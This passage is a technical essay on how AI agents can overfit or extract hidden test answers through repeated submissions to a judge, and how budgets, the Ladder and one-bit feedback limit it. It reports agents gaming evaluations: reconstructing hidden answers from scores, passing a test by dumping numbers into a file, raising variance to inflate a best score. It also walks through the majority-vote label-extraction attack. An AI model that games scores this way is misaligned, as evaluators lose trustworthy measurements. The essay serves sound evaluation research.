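Secrecy depends on the number of submissions allowed multiplied by how much each answer reveals. An evaluator who cares only about secrecy can allow many submissions if each answer reveals very little, or can give full detail on cases that do not count toward the final score. The bit count addresses secrecy directly.

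The best of many scores can be too high by luck, even if the agent has not identified any hidden answers. Statistical guarantees against this error depend on how many submissions the agent makes and how it chooses them.

Sometimes a limit is part of the task, and removing it would change the task. Wang and colleagues call their episode budget "part of the capability being measured", because an agent must decide what information is worth acquiring. In one *EdgeBench* task, the agent estimates the integrals of hidden functions from a limited number of queries. In another, it chooses which satellite images to request labels for, within a fixed budget, and uses the labelled images to train a detector of roof damage.

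### What rationing costs the agent

The main objection to rationing is that it also discourages useful experiments. An agent with five submissions may avoid a promising idea because it will probably fail, or may use its submissions on small, safe changes.

The gravitational-wave run in *EdgeBench* gives this objection some support. The agent's best score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 out of 100 over 224 submissions, but only 27 of them raised it by at least 0.1 points. Most of the others were exploratory. An agent limited to five submissions could not have worked this way. It might have found the same improvements with local checks, but we can't tell from this run.

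Agents can also waste a small submission budget on trivial faults. In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, four of the 15 runs on the leaderboard scored 0.0000 on their first submission. Those agents used a fifth of their budget to learn that their program found essentially nothing. They might have learned the same from a local check on a few practice photographs, without using a submission. Wang and colleagues' server avoids part of this problem because submissions it does not accept for evaluation don't count against the budget.

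Other results suggest that the number of submissions is often not what holds agents back. In ByteDance Seed's comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged a higher score than GPT-5.5, 51.3 against 48.4, although it submitted less often. In the game competition, GLM-5.3 reached first place in four of the 12 games before using all its full evaluations. In three others it made early progress, but further evaluations kept returning similar results. These agents chose when to submit, though, so the results do not show what would happen if evaluators imposed a tighter limit. A proper test would give the same agent the same task with limits of 5, 50 and 500 submissions, then compare the final artifacts on new cases.

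The objection is strongest for tasks such as the examination papers, where the agent depends on the judge to learn how good its work is. Evaluators can reduce the harm without giving up secrecy. The game competition counts the best version that the agent has submitted for a full evaluation, so a failed experiment cannot lower its final result. Yang and colleagues give this freedom to explore as a reason for the rule. On a game called *Dorado*, GLM-5.3 tried changes that dropped its program to 46th and 43rd place, but it restored its best version each time and eventually finished second. Each failed experiment still used one of its 16 evaluations.

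### Several agents and one set of hidden tests

All of these limits weaken when several agents work on the same task. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues put up to 100 agents on one task for 12 hours. Each agent had its own workspace and could call a scorer. Some agents worked alone, and others worked in teams that could share notes on a forum. A team's score was that of its best verified submission.

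Agents that share their scores can get much more information from the judge than agents that work separately. Suppose ten agents work on the complaint task, each with 60 submissions and exact scores. If they work separately, each final list can depend on at most 598 bits from the judge, and choosing the best of the ten lists adds at most log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. If they share their scores, each agent can use all 600 answers, which carry up to 5,980 bits, almost six times the information in the labels. If the judge gave only yes-or-no answers, the team could still get up to 600 bits by sharing them.

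Cooldowns have the same weakness. Ten agents that each wait two minutes between submissions can together make 3,600 in 12 hours, or one every 12 seconds. Counting judging time against an agent's time limit does not solve this either, because each additional agent has its own limit.

If the submission limit is meant to keep the hidden tests secret, it should apply to the whole set of tests and cover everyone who shares information about those tests. Ten agents would then share 60 submissions and would need a way to decide whose work to submit. Evaluators could instead give each agent different hidden tests, but they would need many more cases, and the agents' scores would be harder to compare. If the limit is only meant to control computing costs, a separate allowance for each agent is reasonable as long as the evaluators count the total.

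Wang and colleagues found that agents scored higher when they shared notes. On an EdgeBench machine-learning task, classifying the nodes of a graph, a team of ten scored 79.0 on average, while the best of ten separate agents scored 69.1. Either better methods or shared knowledge of what the scorer rewards could explain this gap, and the scores alone are not enough to separate the two. The result on a formal mathematics task is easier to interpret, because a proof checker has no hidden answer key for a team to reconstruct. The best of ten teams scored 54.8 on that task, against 19.0 for the best of 100 separate agents, and the gain must have come from better work on the proof.

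## Overfitting to a judge through repeated submissions

The number of bits in a judge's answers limits how much an agent can learn about the hidden labels. It also limits how far the agent's score can differ from its true accuracy, whatever strategy the agent uses. This limit is often too loose to be useful. Both people and agents have overfitted far less than it allows, for reasons that may not hold for every agent.

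### Why the first score is reliable

Suppose the agent in the complaint task chooses its method before the judge has returned any answer, and the method is right on a fraction p of all messages of this kind. If the 1,000 hidden messages are a random sample, the method is right on each one with probability p. Its expected score is therefore p, so the score is an unbiased estimate of the true accuracy.

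Hoeffding's inequality limits the error of a single score. For a fixed method and n independent cases,

P(|score − p| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

With n = 1,000, the right-hand side equals 5% when ε is 4.3 percentage points, so the score has at least a 95% chance of falling within 4.3 points of the true accuracy. Two standard errors gave a narrower range of about 2.9 points for a method that is right 70% of the time. Hoeffding's range is wider because it holds for every true accuracy and involves no approximation.

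All of this holds only if the agent fixed its method without any information about the hidden sample. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain that a score on held-out data is valid because of this independence, and add that researchers rarely use such data only once. The same six researchers had begun the formal study of repeated use in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014).

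In the complaint task, the agent submits labels and can read the hidden messages. As a simplification, the calculations below treat each list of labels as the output of a method that the agent could have applied to any other messages. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) treats contestants' Kaggle submissions the same way.

### How reuse breaks the guarantee

Hoeffding's inequality requires the method to be fixed before the sample is drawn. Once the judge has answered, the agent's next list depends on the sample. If the agent keeps a changed label only when the score rises, it will end up with labels that happen to suit these 1,000 messages. The final score is then too high on average, even though each comparison was accurate.

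Trying many methods is a smaller problem if the agent chooses them all in advance. The largest scoring error among k such methods on n test examples then grows roughly as √(ln k / n), according to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019). When each choice can depend on earlier scores, the error can grow as √(k/n). Going from 60 submissions to 6,000 multiplies the first expression by about 1.5 and the second by 10.

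Blum and Hardt describe a simple attack that achieves the faster growth. The agent submits k lists of random labels and keeps those that score at least 50%. In its final list, it gives each message the label that appears in most of the kept lists. Each kept list agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages.

In the complaint task, about 30 of 60 random lists would score at least 50%, with an average of about 51.3%. A majority vote of those lists would score about 55.5%, or about 67% if the agent started with 600 random lists, even though the agent would have no method for recognising a complaint.

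Rounding the scores does not prevent this attack unless the rounding is very coarse. Blum and Hardt prove that the attack works as long as each reported score is within 1/√n of the exact one, where n is the number of cases. For 1,000 cases, that margin is 3.2 percentage points, and rounding to the nearest whole percent changes a score by at most 0.5. Blum and Hardt also tried the attack on 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the public score. Under Kaggle's usual scoring, the public score became strongly inflated, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed near 50%.

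This kind of overfitting can happen without an attacker. Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst who builds a classifier from 10,000 attributes, using 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones. The analyst finds attributes that correlate with the label in the training data and keeps those whose correlation also holds in the held-out data. The strongest 500 then vote on each example. Analysts often work this way. The labels in the simulation were random, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time, but this one scored over 63% on the held-out data because the analyst had already used that data to choose the attributes.

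### Counting the possible transcripts

To get a guarantee that survives reuse, we can count the methods that the agent might end up with.

By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that one fixed method has an error larger than ε is at most 2 exp(−2nε²). Now suppose we choose N methods before drawing the hidden sample. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. So the chance that at least one of the N methods has an error larger than ε is at most 2N exp(−2nε²).

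An agent that reacts to its scores does not write down its methods in advance, but in principle we could list them for it. If we fix the local data and the agent's random choices, its behaviour depends only on the judge's sequence of answers, which we call a transcript. Without looking at the hidden sample, we could work out which method the agent would finally choose after each possible transcript. This gives a list of N methods, one for each transcript. The union bound covers every method on the list, including the one the agent actually chooses.

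If d is the probability of error we are willing to accept, setting 2N exp(−2nε²) equal to d and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(2N/d) / (2n)).

This is the half-width of a confidence interval around the score. Dwork and colleagues prove a more general version, in which any undesirable result becomes at most N times as likely when the analyst can react to N possible outputs. They call this a description-length bound because N depends on the number of bits needed to write down the transcript. A transcript of b bits has at most 2^b possible values, so each extra bit adds about 0.69 to the logarithm in the formula.

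Suppose the judge in the complaint task returns the exact number of correct labels. Each answer then has 1,001 possible values, and the final list can depend on all 60 answers, so N is 1,001^60. At 95% confidence the half-width is about 46 points, so a score of 75% would show only that the true accuracy is above 29%, a bound too low to be useful. Reducing the half-width to 5 points would take about 84,000 hidden messages if each answer still had only 1,001 possible values. It would take about 143,000 if the judge kept returning exact totals, because a larger test has more possible totals, which increases N.

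The 46-point bound is an upper limit, so it doesn't show that an agent could inflate its score by that much. The majority-vote attack gained only 5.5 points from the same number of answers, but the bound is too loose to rule out a better attack.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm reduces the number of transcripts by withholding most of the scores. It records the best score so far. If a new submission beats that score by more than a fixed margin, the judge returns the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise the judge repeats the best score, so the agent cannot tell whether it missed by a little or a lot.

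Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a submission to the Ladder can beat the record by the required margin only a limited number of times. A complete transcript needs to list only those occasions and the scores returned. With a suitable margin, the error of the best score after k submissions on n test examples grows roughly as the cube root of ln(kn)/n, so additional submissions increase it very little. Blum and Hardt prove that no scoring method can achieve a worst-case error below about √(ln k / n). A known result says that no efficient algorithm can accurately answer many more than n² adaptive questions, but it doesn't apply to the Ladder, which gives no accurate score for submissions that fail to improve.

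With 1,000 cases, the margin in the theory is too coarse for most practical uses. Blum and Hardt therefore offer a version of the Ladder that sets the margin from how much the new submission's results vary from an earlier one's. They applied it to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition on photograph quality. The rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's, and the differences were not statistically significant. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the test shows only that the Ladder did no harm there. The evidence that it helps comes from the majority-vote attack, which produced only a small error when used against the Ladder.

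Dwork and colleagues propose a different form of withholding, called Thresholdout, which compares a method's score on the training data with its score on the hidden data. If the difference is within a threshold, it returns the training score, which the analyst already knows. Otherwise, it returns the hidden score with a small random error added and deducts one from a budget. In the simulation with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result. An agent would learn from such a judge mainly when its local score was misleading, which is close to the calibration that ByteDance Seed wants from the outer loop in *EdgeBench*.

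Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, use a stricter Ladder for AI agents, which returns one bit and never a score:

1. Before the run, the evaluators fix a submission budget and a maximum number of improvements.
2. The judge scores the first submission, records it as the best so far and answers "improved".
3. The judge scores each later submission and compares it with the best so far.
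4. If the new score is better, the judge records the new submission as the best and answers "improved". Otherwise it answers "not improved" and keeps the old one.
5. The run ends when the agent reaches either limit. The best submission is the result.

Suppose the complaint task allows 60 submissions and seven improvements. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so there is only one possible transcript at the first improvement. By the seventh, the six improvements after the first could have come at any of the 59 later submissions, which gives about 45 million possible transcripts. For all seven intervals to hold at once with 95% confidence, we divide the 5% error probability equally, so d is 0.05/7 for each.

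| What the judge returns | Possible transcripts | Half-width with 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| One-bit Ladder, at the first improvement | 1 | 5.3 points |
| One-bit Ladder, at the seventh improvement | 45 million | 10.8 points |
| Yes or no, with no limit on improvements | 2^60 | 15.0 points |
| Score to the nearest whole percent | 101^60 | 37.5 points |
| Number right out of 1,000 | 1,001^60 | 45.7 points |

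A score of 75% at the seventh improvement would therefore put the true accuracy between about 64% and 86%. That range is still wide, but about 4,700 hidden messages would narrow it to 5 points on either side of the score. The evaluators must fix both limits before the run, because choosing them afterwards to suit the result would invalidate the calculation.

The limit on improvements also restricts an agent that changes one label at a time. Such an agent can improve on its first list only six times, for a total gain of 0.6 points. With 60 exact scores, it would have gained about 1.8 points.

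However, the same limit penalises an agent that makes real progress in small steps. The gravitational-wave run in *EdgeBench* had 27 improvements of at least 0.1 points in 224 submissions. If a one-bit Ladder had allowed that many improvements on a task with 1,000 yes-or-no cases, the half-width at the last one would have been about 21 points. The Ladder is better suited to tasks where most of the progress comes from a few large changes.

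### One-bit feedback in practice

Bertran and colleagues tested whether agents can still make progress with so little feedback. They gave Claude Opus eight machine-learning tasks, and the instructions simply told it to try a range of approaches and use the metric to choose among them. The agent edited a training script, trained a model, submitted it and used the feedback to decide what to try next. The judge scored each model on a validation set, which served as the hidden tests and was not in the agent's workspace. After the run, the researchers scored the models again on a separate, unseen holdout set.

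The agents ran each task three times with numerical scores and three times with the one-bit Ladder. On all eight tasks, the agents with one-bit feedback matched or slightly outperformed those with numerical scores on the holdout set.

The five classification tasks also allowed a direct check of the guarantee, with 50 submissions and seven improvements. The gaps between validation and holdout accuracy ranged from 0.0 to 1.9 points, and each fell within its theoretical half-width, which ranged from about 0.6 to 2.5 points. These half-widths are much narrower than those for the complaint task, mainly because the validation sets had 5,000 to 50,000 cases. Bertran and colleagues also replaced Hoeffding's inequality with a tighter one for yes-or-no results, which nearly halves the width when accuracy is around 94%. At 70% accuracy it would help less, reducing the complaint task's half-width from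 10.8 points to about 10.

When agents received numerical scores, some ran for several hundred iterations, and their validation and holdout results still stayed close on all eight tasks. This is probably the most relevant result for a gated judge that returns a total score. The agents had no special encouragement to exploit the score, though, and the experiment used only one model family.

Bertran and colleagues suggest that one bit was enough because the agent mostly chose between quite different strategies, whose effects were large enough to show up as "improved" or "not improved". The training data may have helped too, since an agent can set some of it aside and compute numerical scores locally. An agent that writes examination papers has no such local scores, so these results don't show that one bit would be enough for it.

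### Compressing a strategy into 32 tokens

The same researchers also limited the information that could leave a run. Whenever an agent using numerical scores reached a new best result, a second agent read the record of its work and described the strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens. A third agent then built a model using only this description and the training data, without access to the validation set or the first agent's code.

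If the third agent's model does as well as the first agent's, the strategy cannot have depended on much detailed knowledge of the validation cases, because the description is too short to contain it. For example, one description specified an image classifier's layer sizes, learning rate and a few other settings in 63 tokens.

| Dataset | Task | Validation cases | Results reproduced from 32 tokens |
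|---|---|---|---|
| Folktables | Predict whether a person earns over $50,000 | 50,000 | 4 of 4 |
| Gene expression (synthetic) | Classify samples with 20,000 features | 20,000 | 4 of 4 |
| SST-2 | Classify text as positive or negative | 20,000 | 4 of 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Sort small images into 10 classes | 5,000 | 7 of 8 |
| ImageNet-1K | Sort images into 1,000 classes | 25,000 | 5 of 7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Remove noise from images | 5,000 | 5 of 5 |
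| HH-RLHF | Predict which reply people preferred | 5,000 | 4 of 4 |
| WikiText-103 | Predict text | 5 million tokens | 5 of 5 |

The third agent reproduced 38 of 41 results from 32-token descriptions. On one language-modeling strategy, performance held steady when the description was cut to 16 tokens but fell sharply at eight. An agent given an empty description did only about as well as the first agent's first attempt, so the short descriptions carried useful information.

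A reproduction counted as successful if the model's validation result was no more than 5% worse than the original in relative terms. With an original accuracy of 94%, a model could lose 4.7 points and still pass, so overfitting by one or two points could go unnoticed.

The formal guarantee is also weaker than the short descriptions suggest. If the agents' vocabulary had 100,000 tokens, a confidence interval that accounts for every possible 32-token description would have a half-width of about 20 percentage points on 5,000 cases. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that this bound is loose, because most token strings do not describe a strategy. The bound also covers only the reproduced model and not the first agent's, although a close match between the two is evidence that the first agent's strategy was simple.

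To check that the method could detect overfitting, the researchers deliberately caused it. They told agents to maximize validation performance at all costs and let them read the validation examples and labels. For some tasks they also used fewer validation examples (200 instead of 5,000 on CIFAR-10) or added wrong labels. In 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result in relative terms. Descriptions of up to 128 tokens failed to reproduce any of these 38 checkpoints, and they also failed for six of the other 64.

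This stress test shows that compression can expose severe overfitting, but it does not test a gated judge. The agents overfitted mostly by training on the validation examples, which an agent cannot do if it receives only scores. A better test would put an agent under the same pressure, with exact scores and hundreds of submissions but no access to the examples. The agent might try to recover the labels from its scores, or it might keep improving its models as usual.

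### What happened in 120 Kaggle competitions

Human contestants have faced that kind of pressure for years. Each competition that Roelofs and colleagues studied had at least 1,000 submissions. In the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, most of the average differences between public and private scores were under 2 points, and they were positive about as often as negative, as expected by chance.

Five competitions had larger gaps, but all five had unusual test sets. One did not split its cases at random. Another had about 4,000 cases from only seven people, and the other three had at most 209 cases in either the public or the private part. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test cases as a reasonable minimum.

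The best submissions showed slightly more signs of overfitting. In one of the most popular competitions, the top 10% had public scores about 1 point too high. A stricter statistical test also found more differences between public and private scores than chance would explain, especially among the top submissions. But with hundreds of thousands of test cases, even a tiny difference is statistically significant. In the busiest competition, which had 35,247 submissions and 249,344 public cases, public and private scores still agreed closely.

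Roelofs and colleagues use their findings to question whether limiting test reuse makes results more reliable. Their evidence doesn't support going that far, because Kaggle already limited how often contestants could submit. Contestants also knew that the private score would decide the ranking, so they gained nothing by inflating the public score. An agent whose gated score is also its final score lacks this reason to avoid inflating it.

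Results for automated searches are less reassuring. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) examined programs that repeatedly adjust a model's settings to improve its validation score. About 40% of the runs showed some overfitting from this process. According to Bertran and colleagues, the effect was usually mild, but some searches ended with settings that generalized worse than the defaults.

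### Why overfitting is rare, and when agents may be exceptions

Some explanations concern how people use their scores. Blum and Hardt point out that analysts who only check whether they have beaten their previous best are in effect using the Ladder, even if the judge returns exact scores. Zrnic and Hardt (2019), in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, prove better bounds for analysts who make little use of old results or give too much weight to their first ones. The worst case occurs only when an analyst makes the best possible use of every answer.

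An agent can come much closer to that, because it can easily save every score to a file and write a program to analyse them all. The agent that rebuilt the hidden answers to ByteDance Seed's fluid-flow task did this. So these explanations cover agents that use the judge to compare ideas, but not agents that treat its scores as equations to solve for the hidden answers.

Another explanation is that people tend to submit similar models. Mania and colleagues compared 66 image classifiers and found that two models were, on average, both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. If two models make nearly the same mistakes, an unusually easy sample raises both scores, so testing the second adds little to the chance of getting a misleading score. For models chosen in advance, accounting for this similarity allowed about four times as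 many tests with the same guarantee.

Agents based on the same language model probably also produce similar programs, so this protection may often apply to them. It disappears if an agent deliberately varies its submissions to extract information. For instance, the random lists in the majority-vote attack agree with one another on only about half the messages.

Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) show in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that overfitting becomes harder as the number of classes grows, if the analyst has no prior knowledge of the labels. This helps explain the good record against overfitting of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The protection is weakest in yes-or-no tasks such as sorting complaints. Prior knowledge also weakens it, since an agent with a good classifier may have narrowed most images to two or three likely classes.

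Bertran and colleagues' explanation is that successful strategies are short. It builds on *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021), which measures a model by the shortest description that would let an expert reproduce its result. The expert knows everything known when the test set was created and nothing discovered since. An agent may not meet this condition, because its language model may have seen the test cases during training. A short prompt, or even a single bit, could then lead it to use memorized answers. Bertran and colleagues took some precautions, such as forbidding pretrained models on ImageNet, but they accept that only newly collected data would settle the question.

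Mania and colleagues expect that several of these explanations work together, but all of them offer less protection when the hidden test set is small. One *EdgeBench* task had 84 hidden cases. If these were a random sample, Hoeffding's inequality would give a confidence interval with a half-width of about 15 points even for the first submission. Protection weakens further when several agents share what they learn. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test cases the Ladder needs for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant holds, so a team of ten agents could need ten times as many.

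The bounds also assume that the hidden cases are a random sample from a larger population. That is reasonable for customer messages or photographs, but a software project's hidden tests are usually a fixed, handwritten set, and it is unclear what a new sample of them would be. For such tests, a half-width has no obvious meaning, although counting bits still shows how much an agent could learn about them.

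A short strategy can still exploit a fault in the test. Writing every number below ten million into a file was enough to pass a token-counting task. That trick would fit easily into a 32-token prompt and would work just as well on new datasets with the same kind of test. The bounds would not detect it, because they compare a score with the score the same test would give on new cases.

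## Luck in the best score

An agent's best score can be too high even if the agent ignores everything the judge tells it. Suppose that in the complaint task the agent writes 60 lists of labels before it submits any of them. Each list comes from a different method, every method is right on 70% of all messages of this kind, and the methods make their mistakes independently of one another. A single list then has about a 2% chance of scoring 73% or more on the 1,000 hidden messages, but the chance that at least one of the 60 does so is about 72%.

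The expected best score of N such submissions on n cases is approximately

p + c_N × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The square root is the standard error of one score, here 1.45 percentage points. The factor c_N is the average value of the largest of N random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

c_N = ∫ x · N · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(N−1) dx.

Here φ(x) is the normal density at x, and Φ(x)^(N−1) is the probability that the other N − 1 draws are all below x. For 60 draws, c_N is about 2.32, so the expected best score is 70 + 2.32 × 1.45, or about 73.4%.

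| Submissions | c_N | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70.0% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 72.2% |
| 60 | 2.32 | 73.4% |
| 360 | 2.94 | 74.3% |

Going from 60 submissions to 360 adds only 0.9 points, because c_N is always below √(2 ln N), which grows very slowly. A graph of the best score so far would rise steeply at first and then level off, much as it would for a learning agent, even though the methods were not improving. On a new sample of messages, the winning method would score 70% on average.

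This makes overfitting harder to diagnose. Bertran and colleagues study the gap between the best model's result on the reused validation data and its expected result on new data. In the example, that gap would be 3.4 points even though the agent never used a score to decide what to submit next, so a gap of this size is not evidence of adaptive reuse.

Some submissions are usually better than others, so the best score reflects both quality and luck. Suppose the methods' true accuracies varied around 70% with a standard deviation of 1.45 points, the same as the sampling error. The best of 60 scores would average about 74.8%, and the method behind it would have a true accuracy of about 72.4%, so half of its lead over the 70% average would be real. With 10,000 hidden messages, about 91% of the lead would be real.

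### Why similar submissions need less correction

An unusually easy sample raises the scores of similar methods together, so taking the highest score adds only the luck that the methods do not share. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the expected best score is approximately

p + c_N × √(1 − ρ) × √(p(1 − p)/n).

Two independent methods with 70% accuracy are both right or both wrong on 58% of messages. If that share were 85%, as it was for Mania and colleagues' image classifiers, ρ would be 0.64 and the expected best of 60 scores would fall from 73.4% to 72.0%. If the share were 99%, which is plausible for an agent that makes small changes to one program, the expected best would be 70.5%.

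An agent that changes one label at a time gets little of this kind of luck, but it still gains its 1.8 points by fitting to 60 exact scores.

### Two cases from EdgeBench's development

In the complaint task, the standard error depends only on the accuracy and the number of messages, but in a game an agent can deliberately increase it. *EdgeBench* describes an agent that was writing a program to play the dungeon game NetHack. The agent removed a fixed random seed after recognising that more variable results would raise its chance of one very high score. Over 311 submissions, its best score was 1,501 and its mean was 484.

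Some of that difference may be real, since the mean includes early and experimental versions that were probably worse. But luck could account for all of it. If the scores were normally distributed around an unchanging mean, a standard deviation of about 350 would be enough to make 1,501 the expected best of 311 scores.

Counting the best score can favor a program with a lower average. Over 311 submissions, a program that averages 500 with a standard deviation of 100 has an expected best score of about 790, while one that averages 450 with a standard deviation of 300 has an expected best score of about 1,320.

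The first judge for the walking-robot task reused its seed, which caused a different problem. One run scored 301.5 on the judge's single episode but averaged about 12 over 100 local episodes. Another run searched for a small hand-written controller that did well on the judge's formula.

Luck varies between NetHack evaluations, so resubmitting the best program would probably have produced a much lower score. The robot's program would have scored 301.5 every time. Repeating the same test can therefore expose a lucky score in NetHack, but only new seeds would show that the agent had fitted the robot's program to a sample of one.

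Neither score is an official result, but the published learning curves also use best-so-far scores, and averaging them over 134 tasks does not remove the luck. Errors in ordinary scores tend to cancel because the scores are too high about as often as too low, but the best of many scores is too high on average in every task where luck plays a part. *EdgeBench* acknowledges that the best of many independent attempts rises by luck alone, and its comparison of continuous runs with restarts suggests that luck is not the whole explanation.

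Researchers can add the same kind of luck to a score when they choose which run to report. The first version of *FML-bench* (2025), a benchmark for research agents, ran each agent three times and reported the best test-set result. If the three runs differ only by chance, reporting the best one adds about 0.85 standard deviations to the score on average. The revised version (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports the mean of three runs instead.

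The choice matters because runs can differ widely. On one continual-learning task in the revised benchmark, the agent with the highest overall average had a mean improvement of 0.349 and a spread of 0.339 between runs. If that spread is a standard deviation, its best run must have reached at least 0.54.

### MLE-bench and AIRA2's protocol

Luck can also mislead an agent that gets no scores from the judge. OpenAI's MLE-bench gives agents 75 past Kaggle competitions and compares their results with the human leaderboards. The agent has labeled training data but does not learn its score on the hidden tests. It must choose among its programs using local estimates of their quality, so it may pick one with a lucky local score over a better one.

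*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta system designed to address this problem. The system keeps a collection of candidate programs, and eight agents work on them in parallel, each with its own GPU. An agent usually takes one program and tries to improve it, but sometimes combines two. The system picks programs with higher scores more often, so a falsely high score can misdirect much of the later work.

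To make the scores more reliable, the system randomly splits the labeled training data once and uses the same split for every program and run.

| Data | What the agents see | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of the training data | Inputs and labels | Training models |
| 10% for the search | Only each program's score | Deciding which programs to build on |
| 10% for selection | No labels or scores | Choosing the final program after the search ends |
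| MLE-bench's test set | No labels or scores | Measuring the result |

Agents never report their own scores. When an agent finishes a program, the system runs it in a separate container and returns only the score on the search data. In the terms used for the complaint task, this is gated feedback from a judge with no fixed submission budget, followed by two measurements the agent doesn't see. The drawback is that a fifth of the labeled data is never used to train the final program.

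The team tested the system on 30 of the MLE-bench competitions, with three 72-hour runs on each. The main measure is percentile rank, which is 100 for first place on the leaderboard and 0 for last. The full system averaged 71.8 after 24 hours and 76.0 after 72. Without the evaluation protocol, it averaged 56.8 and 56.3 at the same times. The protocol therefore added 15.0 points at 24 hours and 19.7 at 72.

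Those figures come from the results table, but the text gives the gains as 13.0 and 18.4 points. Hambardzumyan and colleagues do not explain the difference. One likely cause is that the number of runs varied between tasks. The full system's medal rates fit 90 runs, three for each task, while the rates for the version without the protocol fit 101, so some tasks must have had more runs than others. For example, that version's rate of bronze medals or better at 24 hours was 46.5%, which matches 47 out of 101 but no whole number out of 90. If the table averages over runs and the text averages over tasks, the two would differ slightly.

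The effect is large on either count. If we treat the two sets of runs as independent, the difference in the table has a standard error of about 5.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain a loss of 15 or 20 points.

### Were earlier agents overfitting?

Earlier studies found that research agents could do worse on the test set as they searched for longer, and attributed this to overfitting. Hambardzumyan and colleagues argue that the real cause was noise in the evaluation. Without their protocol, agents make their own validation splits, score their own programs and report the results. A program can then get the best score because its split was easy or its scoring code was wrong.

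The complaint task shows why changing the split between comparisons causes trouble. Suppose an agent compares a method that is 72% accurate with one that is 70% accurate, and tests each on a different sample of 200 messages. It will pick the worse method about 33% of the time. If it tests both on the same 200 messages, and the methods are both right or both wrong on 95% of them, it will pick the worse one only about 10% of the time, because most of the luck in the sample affects both scores equally.

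A scoring bug can do more damage than an unlucky split. In one MLE-bench competition, the task was to predict which of two chatbots a person would prefer, or whether they would call it a tie. The agent's program stored the correct answers as words, but the scoring function expected numbers, so the function returned an error of 0.0, a perfect score, for any predictions. A search that selected programs by this score would never replace this one, because no correctly scored program could beat it.

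The argument that noise was the whole problem relies on two results from runs with the protocol. When the team chose programs by their scores on the search data, test performance kept rising for all 72 hours. Choosing by the unsearched selection data made little difference. If the system had been overfitting the search data, programs with high search scores should have done worse on the test set as the search went on, and choosing by the unsearched data should have yielded better programs.

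These results are good evidence that the system did not overfit much to a fixed set of hidden labels. They agree with what Bertran and colleagues found when agents received numerical scores. The first result is the weaker evidence, because mild overfitting could slow an agent's progress without making its test results fall.

These results don't settle what happened in the earlier systems. Removing the protocol changed at least four things at once: agents could see the validation labels, they computed their own scores, different programs used different splits, and there was no separate data for the final choice. An agent that can see the validation labels can train on them, as many of Chen and colleagues' agents did with public labels. The experiment found no sign of memorisation, but its conditions made memorisation difficult, so it cannot rule it out where the labels were visible. A better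 test would keep the split fixed and score every program externally, but let the agents see the labels. If performance still kept rising, visible labels were not the problem.

The decline may also be smaller than the text suggests. Without the protocol, the average percentile rank fell by half a point between 24 and 72 hours, and each average had a standard error above 4. The share of runs that earned a medal rose slightly, from 46.5% to 47.5%. The table therefore shows a plateau, although performance may have peaked before 24 hours.

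Noise remains a plausible explanation, given the scoring bug and the effect of changing splits. The team says true overfitting could become a problem as agents get more computing power.

### How much a poor choice costs

The selection gap is the difference in test score between the submission an agent picks as its best and the one that did best on the hidden tests. With its protocol, AIRA2 had a gap of about 4 percentile-rank points after 24 hours and slightly less after 72.

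*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) measured the gap for five ways of spending 24 hours. Every agent used the same language model, GLM 5.2, on 29 MLE-bench tasks.

| How the agent worked | Chosen submission | Best submission | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 |
| Search that balances new and proven ideas | 66.9 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
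| Always revising the highest-scoring program | 66.2 | 69.0 | 2.8 |
| Always revising the latest program | 64.7 | 66.9 | 2.2 |
| One continuous session | 69.3 | 71.2 | 1.9 |

The best submissions from the independent attempts and the continuous session were almost equally good. The continuous session finished 5 points ahead because the agent chose better among its submissions. The 95% confidence intervals for the two gaps, 4.3 to 9.6 points and 0.8 to 3.2 points, do not overlap.

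Brilliantov and colleagues hypothesize that the continuous session has an advantage because it reuses one validation split. Independent attempts each design their own split, so the system has to rank scores that aren't on a common scale. They note that a proper test would vary the number of splits separately from the number of submissions.

Part of any selection gap comes from luck in the test scores. In the earlier example of 60 equally accurate lists, a list that the agent picks using its own local data scores 70.0% on average with the judge, while the highest of the 60 scores averages 73.4%. The selection gap is 3.4 points, although no choice was better than any other. Luck also produces larger gaps for agents whose programs are more varied, even if they validate all of them on the same data. Independent attempts probably produce more varied programs, so bad choices don't account for all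 of their 6.8-point gap.

The same caution applies to running several agents at once. On 14 of the harder tasks, with a 12-hour limit, running three parallel sessions instead of one raised the best test score from 63.2 to 70.4, but the chosen submission's score rose only from 58.8 to 59.8. More submissions made a high test score more likely, but the system could not identify which submission had achieved it, and some of the increase in the best score was probably luck.

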